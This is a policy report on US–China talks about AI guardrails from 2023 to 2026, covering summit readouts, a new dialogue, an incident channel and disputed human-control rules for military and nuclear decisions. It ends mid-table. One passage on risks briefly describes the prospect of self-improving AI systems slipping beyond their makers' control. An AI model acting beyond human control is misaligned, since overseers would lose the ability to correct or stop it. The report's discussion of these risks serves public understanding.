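# Talks between heads of government on AI guardrails: their results, and the alternatives of treaties and technical checks

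## What a leaders' meeting can commit a government to

Since 2023 the presidents of the United States and China have discussed limits on artificial intelligence (AI) at their in-person meetings, as have larger groups of leaders at international summits. The two presidents last met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Afterwards Donald Trump told NBC that he and Xi Jinping both wanted guardrails on AI, "at least on a minimal basis". When asked what that would involve, he replied that they "didn't get into definitions". *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian news report, takes both remarks from Reuters.

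Here, a guardrail means any agreed limit or safeguard on building or using AI. The leaders who use the word have not defined it. In May, on the flight home from an earlier summit in Beijing, reporters asked Trump which guardrails he meant, and he said "the guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). The day after the Shenzhen summit, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details on what these would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

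A statement like that could be the beginning of a policy or just pleasant talk after a meeting. Which it is depends on how such meetings produce results and what kind of result this statement was.

### How a summit result comes about

Officials do most of the work before the leaders meet. They find out what the other side would accept and prepare the wording or arrangements for their leaders to approve. A few days before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York, mainly to talk about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* reports that Bessent left that meeting with a name for a new bilateral dialogue and an American proposal that each country notify the other of certain events. By the end of the week, both governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents,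 even though Trump had posted on the day he received Xi that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". This suggests that the officials had settled most of the arrangement before the two presidents met.

Leaders have less time to talk at a summit than the ceremony suggests. China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said the two leaders spent nearly nine hours together at the Beijing summit in May, but his total in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat says Xi-Trump meeting fruitful* (2026) includes a banquet and a visit as well as the formal talks and a private meeting. The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and Trump spent his opening remarks on Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, trade and American farmers. That left too little time to define a limit on AI. Trump's admission about definitions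 is therefore less damning than it sounds, because definitions are officials' work. The open question is whether he and Xi told their officials to do it.

After the talks, each government publishes its own account, known as a readout, which the other side need not have approved. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the English account of the Shenzhen talks from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for relations in general. But it reports only Xi as calling on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Its summary of Trump's remarks doesn't mention AI, although a fuller summary in *Доналд Тръмп*, from the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that he favoured wider cooperation on farm goods, energy and AI. Neither account contains an agreement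 on guardrails.

Governments can also give different accounts of a point they both mention. After the September summit, the White House said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, though elsewhere it means AI far beyond human ability. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term. The name matters little, but governments could also differ over whether they had agreed to a limit on weapons.

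Finally, even a vague remark from a president can give officials the permission they usually need to open talks with a rival power. In May, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described diplomats as working with the presidents' authorisation and trade teams as acting on their instructions. After the Shenzhen meeting, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that working teams must now put the leaders' understandings into practice (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

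Acting on a summit agreement takes time even on an easier subject like trade, where each side knows what it wants to buy and sell. After the May summit, the two governments set up a Board of Trade to work on tariff cuts for selected goods. The White House said in September that the board was operating, and officials held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, half a year after the summit.

### From a remark to a treaty

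Nearly everything leaders have jointly produced on AI is a political commitment, a promise between governments that is not legally binding. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, usually after ratification. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Several other forms fall between a chance remark and a treaty, and they differ in how hard they are to abandon.

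| Result | Whom it binds | Is it public? | What breaking it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken remark | The speaker, politically; nobody in law | Only if someone repeats it outside the room | Some embarrassment; the speaker can claim to have meant something else |
| One-sided readout | The government that published it, politically | Yes, in that government's words | Almost nothing for the other side, which never endorsed the wording |
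| Matching readouts | Both governments, politically, as far as the two texts overlap | Yes, in two versions | Each side can quote the other's own text against it |
| Joint statement | Every government that adopted it, politically | Normally, in a single text | A visible breach of one's own words, which third countries can also point to |
| Standing channel | The governments, and in practice the offices that run it | Its existence, usually; the messages, rarely | The loss of a working contact; the other side notices an unanswered call at once |
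| Treaty | The state, including later governments | Almost always | Legal responsibility; other parties may suspend their own duties |

The best-known claim to come out of Shenzhen belongs in the top row. On 20 November Bessent told the business channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The claim is therefore a second-hand spoken remark by a minister from one side. If Washington accused Beijing of breaking the understanding, it could quote only Xi's general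 line about human control.

The September channel for AI incidents is better documented. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, records that both governments announced it in their own statements, so neither can now plausibly say that the other made it up.

In Shenzhen that same Thursday, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also adopted a four-point joint declaration, which the Kremlin and Chinese state media published. It did not cover AI; the Romanian report lists its subjects as strategic stability, international security, supplies of petroleum products and reform of the United Nations. Perhaps no AI text was ready, since the official dialogue on AI had barely begun. Even so, the leaders were able to agree on a text that covered fuel supplies, so the lack of one on AI is a reason not to read much into "at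 least on a minimal basis". A joint text does not show that leaders agreed on much, either. In NPR's assessment, the three-way meeting yielded only an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

A standing channel is the hardest to place in the order, because it is a mechanism rather than a promise. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described the planned channel as a direct line for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. A government can set up such a line and then ignore it. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times before the September summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffs it and how much each government prioritises it.

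The table ranks promises by the consequences of breaking them, which depend as much on how precise a promise is as on its form. If no act would count as a breach, the promise requires nothing of a government, whether a president mentions it on television or a parliament ratifies it. Currently, no act would breach Trump's minimal guardrails. Nor could anyone verify compliance with them, because an inspector has to know what to look for.

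A definition of the military understanding Bessent described would have to settle which operations are "major" and what counts as a human "being involved". Volny.centrum.cz, a Czech news site, asks in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether it would be enough for a person to approve a whole operation, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. An officer who signed one order and let software choose targets for a week would comply under the first reading but commit a long series of violations under the second. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would operate or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

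### The risks leaders talk about

Four kinds of danger recur in these talks, and they would need different guardrails.

The oldest AI issue between the two presidencies is its use in nuclear and other military decisions. In November 2024 Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, agreed with Xi that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with people. Bessent's version covers a wider range of operations. Armies use AI to recognise objects in drone images, analyse intelligence and assess possible threats, which raises the worry that AI's mistakes or speed could start or widen a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. He conceded that experts still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error would lead to war.

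In an AI-enabled cyberattack, an AI system finds weaknesses in software, or writes the code that exploits them, faster than human hackers could. Concern about such attacks was the main reason AI was on the agenda in May 2026. A month earlier, the American company Anthropic had published an assessment of Mythos Preview, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. Tech Times reports that Mythos found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, one of them 27 years old, and could chain several exploits together without human help. It found nearly 300 flaws in the Firefox browser alone, compared with roughly 20 found by an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic was assessing its own model, but senior White House officials were concerned enough to raise the issue with reporters.

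Misuse by criminals and terrorists means using a capable model to do harm that they could not do unaided, such as making a biological weapon or defrauding thousands of people at once. This should be the easiest danger for the two states to agree on, since neither is the attacker, although the distinction between a criminal's attack and a rival state's is not always clear. Bessent complained in the same CNBC interview that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and gave this as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead.

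Loss of control is the most speculative of the four and potentially the worst. It means AI systems act in ways their makers did not intend and cannot stop. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun using their best models to train the next ones, and that both fear this self-improvement could put AI beyond human control. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times smarter than they are.

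"Human control" therefore has two meanings in these talks. Bessent means a military rule that a person takes part before a major operation begins. Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control could include that rule, but it reads more naturally as a remark about the technology as a whole, and the Chinese account of Shenzhen names no limits on military systems. Each president can sincerely report that the other agreed with him about human control even if they mean different things by it.

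### Why two countries, and why companies

Chinese and American officials agree on little about AI, but they do agree that their two countries matter most. Trump told reporters that Xi had described AI to him in May as a contest between their two countries, with everyone else behind (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*). The same month, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the two countries leading AI powers (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). These are the two governments' own assessments, and both have reasons to favor a view that leaves out other countries.

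Most observers regard two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as furthest ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos in six to twelve months. The United States also controls much of the supply of advanced AI chips. China may buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, only under licence, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If both men are right, China is far behind in hardware but close behind in models. A limit that bound both countries would then cover most of the frontier, but leaving either out would miss one of the main developers. The same facts make the two governments rivals. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

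Neither government builds most of this technology. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, specialised chips and a small pool of very well-paid researchers, which companies have assembled with investors' money because they expect to sell the results. Nuclear weapons came out of state programmes, so a leader who promised restraint was making a promise about weapons his own government controlled. With AI, a company can act first and governments respond. Anthropic decided for itself not to release Mythos Preview to the public, and the two governments discussed the consequences at a summit a month later. A president who promises guardrails is mostly making a promise about how firms he does not run will behave, and his promise does not bind them until a law, an order or a contract applies to them.

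## What Biden and Xi agreed on AI, 2023–2024

Before Trump returned to office, Biden discussed AI with Xi at two meetings a year apart, and officials from the two governments held a day of talks in between. The most specific result was one sentence about nuclear weapons.

### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California. Their only agreement on AI was that their governments would hold talks. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through those talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), listed talks on AI as an area of cooperation, alongside a working group on narcotics, but did not mention the risks of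 AI. The ministry also reported Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests".

The US had announced talks about the dangers of AI, while China had described them as talks about cooperation. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that its form and substance were unclear.

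Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Xi and Wang Yi were convinced "at a conceptual level" of the need to cooperate, and that they had authorised the talks. But the two men felt much less urgency than the Americans did and expected a long process, and officials took six months to meet.

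### Geneva, May 2024

The first round took place on 14 May 2024 in a Geneva hotel. It lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology director at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. The Commerce Department also took part. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to the ministry's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. Beijing also sent officials from its ministries of science and industry, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

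Before the talks, American officials said in Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and were "not looking to develop a joint statement". The absence of one therefore doesn't prove that the talks failed. But the officials also ruled out joint research and any bargaining over "technology protection policies", which include the export controls on advanced chips and were the one subject on which the Chinese delegation wanted progress.

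Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the choice of delegates, saying that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, give much the same explanation. The official lists of delegates suggest this is a little too simple, since two of the Chinese ministries work on technology, and the delegations' different instructions probably mattered more than their different expertise.

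The two governments published separate accounts the next day, and each included its own complaint but not the other's. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). According to the official English version of the Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese side stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression".

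Both complaints concern China's access to advanced AI. Before the meeting, an American official told reporters that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies (BusinessLIVE, 2024). Washington sees that as a reason to restrict the technology, but Beijing believes a rival that withholds chips and then proposes limits on the most capable systems is trying to hold China back twice. Sullivan said that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Singer writes that in 2024 Washington rejected the idea of exchanging chips for safety commitments, and he thinks it should do so again.

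That left China with little of substance to win. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment suggested to the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing had other reasons to attend, as it hoped to gain insight and influence through international discussions and to look like a responsible power.

Sullivan thinks the Chinese officials sincerely found the American fears abstract, because Chinese policy concentrated on spreading AI through industry and much less on building a system that could match people at any intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, is sceptical. He points out that Chinese technologists follow the American laboratories closely and say openly that they lack computing power. They could both be right, because Remler's evidence is about technologists, not officials.

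Sullivan later wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the day's talks produced no significant results, but that the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work.

### The two UN resolutions

The two governments reached more agreement in writing at the UN General Assembly, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in 2024. In March the Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on international cooperation to build AI capacity, chiefly in developing countries.

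An American official told Breaking Defense that the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over the March resolution. Still, both General Assembly resolutions dealt with an easier subject than the Geneva talks. They were recommendations, left military AI aside, and did not require the United States to sell chips or China to restrain its laboratories. Each government also got the other to endorse its favourite theme, safety for the Americans and development for the Chinese. The two governments were able to agree on general language about civilian AI in the same months in which their officials made no progress on specific risks.

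### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru. The White House published its account as *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's foreign ministry published two accounts on the same morning, Beijing time. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) came first, and a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed about three and a half hours later.

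| Subject | White House | First Chinese account | Later Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | The presidents "stressed" the same need | The presidents "affirmed" the same need |
| Risks and safety of AI | Address the risks and improve safety | No mention | Deal with the risks and make AI safer |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | No mention | Consider the risks seriously and take a "prudent and responsible attitude" |
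| UN resolutions | Each side co-sponsored the other's | The same | The same |

By midday, the two governments' texts on AI matched almost phrase for phrase. Officials had probably settled the wording in advance, and the ministry had shortened it in its first account. The nuclear sentence was in all three texts. After the meeting, Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

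Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but many summaries describe a broader agreement. The Los Angeles Times described an accord to keep AI out of "the command and control of nuclear weapons", and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) refers to an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Command and control normally also includes the sensors that detect an attack and the networks that carry warnings and orders.

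Suppose an AI system scans satellite and radar data, reports incoming missiles and ranks the possible responses, and a president with a few minutes to decide picks the top one. A person has made the decision, so the government has kept its word, even if the warning was false and nobody had time to question it. The sentence does not cover AI used for early warning, intelligence analysis or choosing targets, or AI in conventional forces, although a conventional war is one of the more likely ways for a nuclear war to start. The presidents' remark about military AI covers these uses, but it would be hard to show that a particular system was not "prudent and responsible". The understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 would cover some of these uses.

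The sentence does not mention AI, so read literally it would also rule out a launch by an automatic system that doesn't use AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) does mention AI, referring to human control "instead of AI".

The statement is also not a formal agreement, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out. Neither president made his restraint conditional on the other's. Each thought it wise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and the governments negotiated only when and where to announce that view.

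### Why one sentence took a year

Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, which would put the start of the effort at or before the Woodside summit. That is odd if both governments already agreed with it. Hardly anyone argues for letting a machine start a nuclear war, and Bloomberg reported that both delegations in Geneva stressed their wish to prevent one. (Accounts conflict on this: VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) suggests that the Geneva talks did not reach the nuclear question.)

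Sullivan gives two reasons for the delay. Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk, even harmless ones. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would have exposed a difference with Russia by signing alongside the United States. If he is right, the negotiators would have needed little time to agree on the principle and spent the year on the diplomatic consequences of stating it publicly with Washington.

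China had also stayed out of a 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends that commitment to warning and analysis, which the Lima sentence leaves out. The shorter wording may have been necessary to get China's agreement, though neither government has confirmed this.

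China had also not joined the roughly 53 countries that had signed an American-backed declaration on responsible military AI by May 2024. In September 2024, two months before Lima, delegates at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text that promised human control of nuclear weapons, but China declined to endorse it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) described the Lima agreement as following months of reported Chinese resistance. Unlike the multilateral texts, a statement with Biden alone let Beijing negotiate the wording itself and present it as an understanding between two equal powers. That may help explain why China accepted in Lima something close to what it had declined in Seoul.

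### The second round that never met

The Geneva meeting was meant to be the first of several. Sullivan and Wang Yi met near Beijing in late August 2024 and agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time" (Xinhua, 2024), but they set no date. In Lima both governments praised the dialogue as candid and constructive, but neither mentioned another meeting in its account.

Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the two governments held their last official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and had no formal talks in the two years after it.

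The change of administration in January 2025 explains much of this. During the transition, Sullivan told Trump's incoming team that "they should really pick up that dialogue", but found them more laissez-faire and not particularly interested. Sandia National Laboratories describes the new administration's approach as promoting innovation and keeping regulation from hindering the industry. Even in May 2026, days before Trump flew to Beijing, Aalok Mehta saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said many of them regarded AI as a winner-takes-all race.

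But the dialogue had stalled before Trump took office. Biden's officials and their Chinese counterparts had eight months after Geneva to meet again, and the August agreement allowed it. They had set no date or schedule, so the new administration could end the talks by doing nothing. The newsletter AI Safety in China calls what followed a "two year freeze" in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The freeze lasted until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would start talking about AI again.

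## What Trump and Xi agreed on AI, 2025–2026

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, and then in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. Over those thirteen months, their governments put two AI measures in writing: a dialogue between officials and a communication channel for incidents. American officials have announced other measures, including a rule on military decisions, but only in speeches, interviews and answers to reporters.

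### Busan and Beijing

AI safety was at most a side issue when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the meeting opens with Chinese promises to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, lift export controls on rare earths and end retaliation against American chipmakers. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) also describes the outcome as an understanding on trade. The meeting did not revive the official talks on AI that had lapsed under Biden. Those resumed only in September 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them in advance as the first of the Trump administration.

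By the spring of 2026, the subject had become urgent because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws. While the presidents met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, Bessent told CNBC that the two AI superpowers would start talking and would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Insider.gr's Greek news report *Συνομιλούμε με Κίνα γιατί είμαστε στην πρώτη γραμμή της ΑΙ* says the two governments had signed such a protocol, but it quotes Bessent only as saying that they would create one. Neither government appears to have published a protocol since.

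Bessent also said that Washington was willing to talk because the United States was in the lead, and he doubted that the conversation would be the same if China were that far ahead. This was candid but awkward for a negotiator, because it gives Chinese officials reason to conclude that America will care about shared rules only while it is ahead. Sullivan had met a similar suspicion in 2024.

China's published statements were clearer about AI than the American ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, begins with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", an autumn visit by Xi and greater confidence for businesses and consumers. China's foreign ministry confirmed in May that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between governments. On 4 June a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026),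 repeated this and described the leaders' exchanges on AI as constructive. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from a research centre at Tsinghua University, uses almost the same words, so this was probably the official wording.

The two governments gave different purposes for the talks, as they had after Woodside. Bessent wanted to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, while the People's Daily commentator wanted the two countries to advance both the development and governance of AI.

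### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first meeting took four months to arrange. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads trade negotiations with the United States, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The agenda covered AI, tariffs and critical minerals, according to UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*, a Taiwanese news report. The officials were also working on a trade truce due to expire in November, and Chinese state companies had just ordered 260,000 tonnes of American soybeans.

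After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two governments had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed that each side notify the other of incidents affecting national security. He argued that the world's two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on chips had not come up.

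China was slower to commit. The day after the meeting, Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) noted that China had not said whether it accepted the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, terms Chinese officials use for most meetings. On 24 September, a Commerce Ministry spokesman confirmed that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI. His summary of the talks, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), includes tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils but no alert system.

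The word "first" is odd because in May 2024 China's state broadcaster had called the Geneva talks the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The ministry may have meant the first under the trade mechanism. Either way, restarting the count let both governments begin again without settling what had gone wrong in Geneva.

The Treasury and China's trade negotiators run the new dialogue, whereas diplomats and White House security staff ran the Geneva talks. The trade officials already meet regularly, and the New York meeting was their eighth round of consultations. This helps because the Geneva dialogue ended partly for lack of a date for the next session. But a tariff dispute can now delay talks about AI accidents. Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng has authority over the military, which became relevant in November.

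*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese blogger's post republished by the business site Huxiu, traces the alert channel to a near miss in the spring that CNN reported on 18 September. In the blogger's retelling, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and a boarding force had assembled before a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

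The blogger infers from the dates that the story led to the channel, although he admits that neither government has connected the two. The inference is weak, because CNN's story cannot have prompted the meeting: Reuters had reported in July that the governments were planning AI talks for September. Officials could have known about the near miss since the spring and considered it when drafting the proposal, but there is no public evidence for that.

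Trump received Xi at the White House on Thursday 24 September, during a three-day state visit. He had posted beforehand that super intelligence (SI) would be a big topic and that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), an AFP report, Xi said that day that the two countries had both the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and keep its development under human control. Xi did not ask for any new rule, so his statement doesn't strictly conflict with Trump's, but he described a duty to manage a technology that Trump wanted to leave alone.

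At the end of the visit, late on Friday, the White House published the results in a fact sheet, which Axios covered in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the two countries would create a US–China SI Dialogue to discuss "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Beijing's version came on Saturday, when Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

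These texts have the same content except for the name of the technology. The phrase "risks and benefits" also solved the old problem of what the talks were for, at least on paper, since Washington could point to "risks" and Beijing to "benefits". Two days later Beijing presented the dialogue as a way to advance AI, as The Express Tribune reported in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

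The wording on incidents is weaker than Bessent's proposal that the governments notify each other. Both texts describe a channel for communicating but do not require either government to use it. A government that discovered a serious AI accident and kept quiet would not have broken anything it agreed to in September. Berkowitz also pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give.

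Even so, this was more than Biden's officials had obtained, because the September texts named a month for the next meeting, so a missed meeting would be obvious. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought these modest results might already be close to the most the two governments could achieve together. He said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that cooperation is hard because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still saw some value in talks that helped each government understand the risks.

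### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's agenda on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said in prepared remarks, reported by Reuters and carried by The Straits Times, that the aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

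Testing before release was a new subject, and it is the part of the agenda closest to what AI companies do. It is also delicate, because Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, as VOA noted, and explaining how a laboratory tests a model for dangerous abilities can reveal which abilities it has found. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called joint efforts to improve AI governance indispensable, according to etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026), a Hong Kong news report that includes no remarks from him about testing.

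Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They issued no text on AI. Xi repeated his statement about human control, and after the meeting Trump made his remark to NBC about minimal guardrails.

On 20 November, Trump told reporters at the White House that Xi also liked the name "super intelligence", according to KJZZ. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said. He added, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails."

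### The rule on military decisions

Bessent's CNBC interview on the same day contained the most specific commitment of the period. But in the quotations The Straits Times printed, he stated the rule in three ways that do not mean the same thing.

Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which, read literally, covers even a single drone choosing a single target. He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which leaves out smaller decisions. Finally, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This version is the narrowest because it covers only the start of an operation, not how armed forces conduct it afterwards. It would change very little, because no government is known to let software start a major operation on its own. Bessent was talking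 on television and may not have chosen his words with care, but they are the only record of the rule, so no other source can show which version the presidents meant.

The cargo ship story shows how little the narrow version might require. If CNN's account is right, people were involved throughout: an analyst asked the question, officers believed the answer and ordered the interception, and a more senior analyst stopped it. The operation would have complied with Bessent's rule even if the boarding party had gone ahead because of something a chatbot made up. A rule to prevent that kind of error would have to cover how people check an AI system's answers.

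The only public evidence from the Chinese side is Xi's general statement about human control. He had said much the same at the White House in September, when nobody claimed that the two countries had agreed on a military rule. The public evidence doesn't show whether Bessent is accurately reporting something Xi accepted in the private part of the meeting or mistook Xi's usual phrase for a military commitment.

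It is also unclear how this rule relates to Trump's "joint guardrails". NPR's report of Trump's briefing contains nothing about military decisions. Bessent also described something the presidents had already agreed, while Trump described something they were going to do.

It is also strange to learn of a military rule from a finance minister, because the two defence establishments have their own contacts and used them that month. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that the Washington group had discussed how to carry out the presidents' earlier understandings and avoid miscalculation. To turn Bessent's rule into instructions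 for commanders, the two governments will need these officers or others like them.

Agreeing on a text about the wider military question could take a long time. Beijing revealed after Xi's September visit that the two militaries have been trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents. Progress has been slow because officials in the US administration disagree about it, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Yet ships and aircraft coming too close is a familiar problem, and far easier to define than a machine's part in a decision. The sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi published in Lima took more than a year to negotiate, so a text on the wider military question was unlikely to be ready the day after Shenzhen.

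### The record, step by step

| Step | What Washington said | What Beijing said | In writing? | What is known to have followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | A deal on fentanyl chemicals, minerals and trade | Announced a one-year suspension of some export controls the next month | Yes, on trade | No official AI talks until September 2026 |
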